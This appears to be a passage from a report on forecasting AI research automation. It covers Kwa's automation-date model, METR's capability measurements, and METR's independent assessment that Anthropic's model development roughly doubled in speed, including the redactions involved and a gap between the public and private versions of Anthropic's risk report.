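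Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa varied each constant in turn while drawing the others from their ranges. Changing b and v moved the date most, and the others had modest effects. Raising b to 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, moved the date to 2034. A date after 2036 required both strongly diminishing returns and slow automation.

The value of v matters because going from 50% to 99% automation requires multiplying effective compute by 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the required increase is between about a thousandfold and 240 millionfold. If effective compute grew steadily at his starting rates, 5-fold a year from software and 2.6-fold from hardware, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

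The model is easier to understand and check than its predecessor, and its constants describe things that people can in principle measure. For example, repeated experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers would help determine v. Kwa ruled out superexponential growth by assumption, as a deliberately conservative choice, so the model's narrower range of dates does not mean that he has resolved the uncertainty about such growth. His inputs are "basically educated guesses", and he considers a test against past data infeasible because AI did little of the research before 2025.

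The note also gives only one value for the growth of software efficiency at the start of 2026, 5-fold a year, although Kwa lists measuring algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties. Ho's 80% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. If 1/v is at the middle of its range and growth is steady, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 7.9 years at 2-fold, 5.1 years at 5-fold and 2.7 years at 50-fold. Varying this rate would move the date about as much as varying v.

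### Evidence from later in 2026

Later measurements give forecasters better inputs, but most of these measurements cover tasks with clear answers. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under each of the standard economic models he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

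METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AIs remain weaker where success requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A horizon based on coding tasks could therefore reach a forecaster's threshold before AIs can do the rest of a researcher's job. The threshold is also an assumed constant, and a longer trend line cannot show whether it is set correctly.

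### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Looking inside an AI company is a more direct way to find out whether progress is speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the company's models are improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

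The table gives the estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The last column shows how long it would take, at each rate, to make the progress that used to take four years.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Years for four years of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 2.1 (1.4 to 2.7) |
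| AECI growth under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | 2 (1.3 to 3.1) |

The 95% interval excludes both 1.1 and 1.4, so the analysis choices add uncertainty that the interval does not include, much as training recipes do for scaling exponents. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

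METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, that attributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9 to AI. The 80% is a judgement, not a fitted value, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident in the narrower conclusion that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

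All these rates apply to well-specified tasks, a qualification AP (2026) left out when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimates are also averages over about a year, so they cannot show whether the rate will stay near 2 or keep rising. A forecaster who extends them has to choose between steady and accelerating growth, as AI 2027 did.

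Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results from the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump with no lasting change in pace. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Outsiders can retest the public models, but they cannot test the internal ones or examine the redacted analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

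METR secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which conclusions rest on numbers they cannot see.

METR's access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report that no outsider could have found. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for accelerated research.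 METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.
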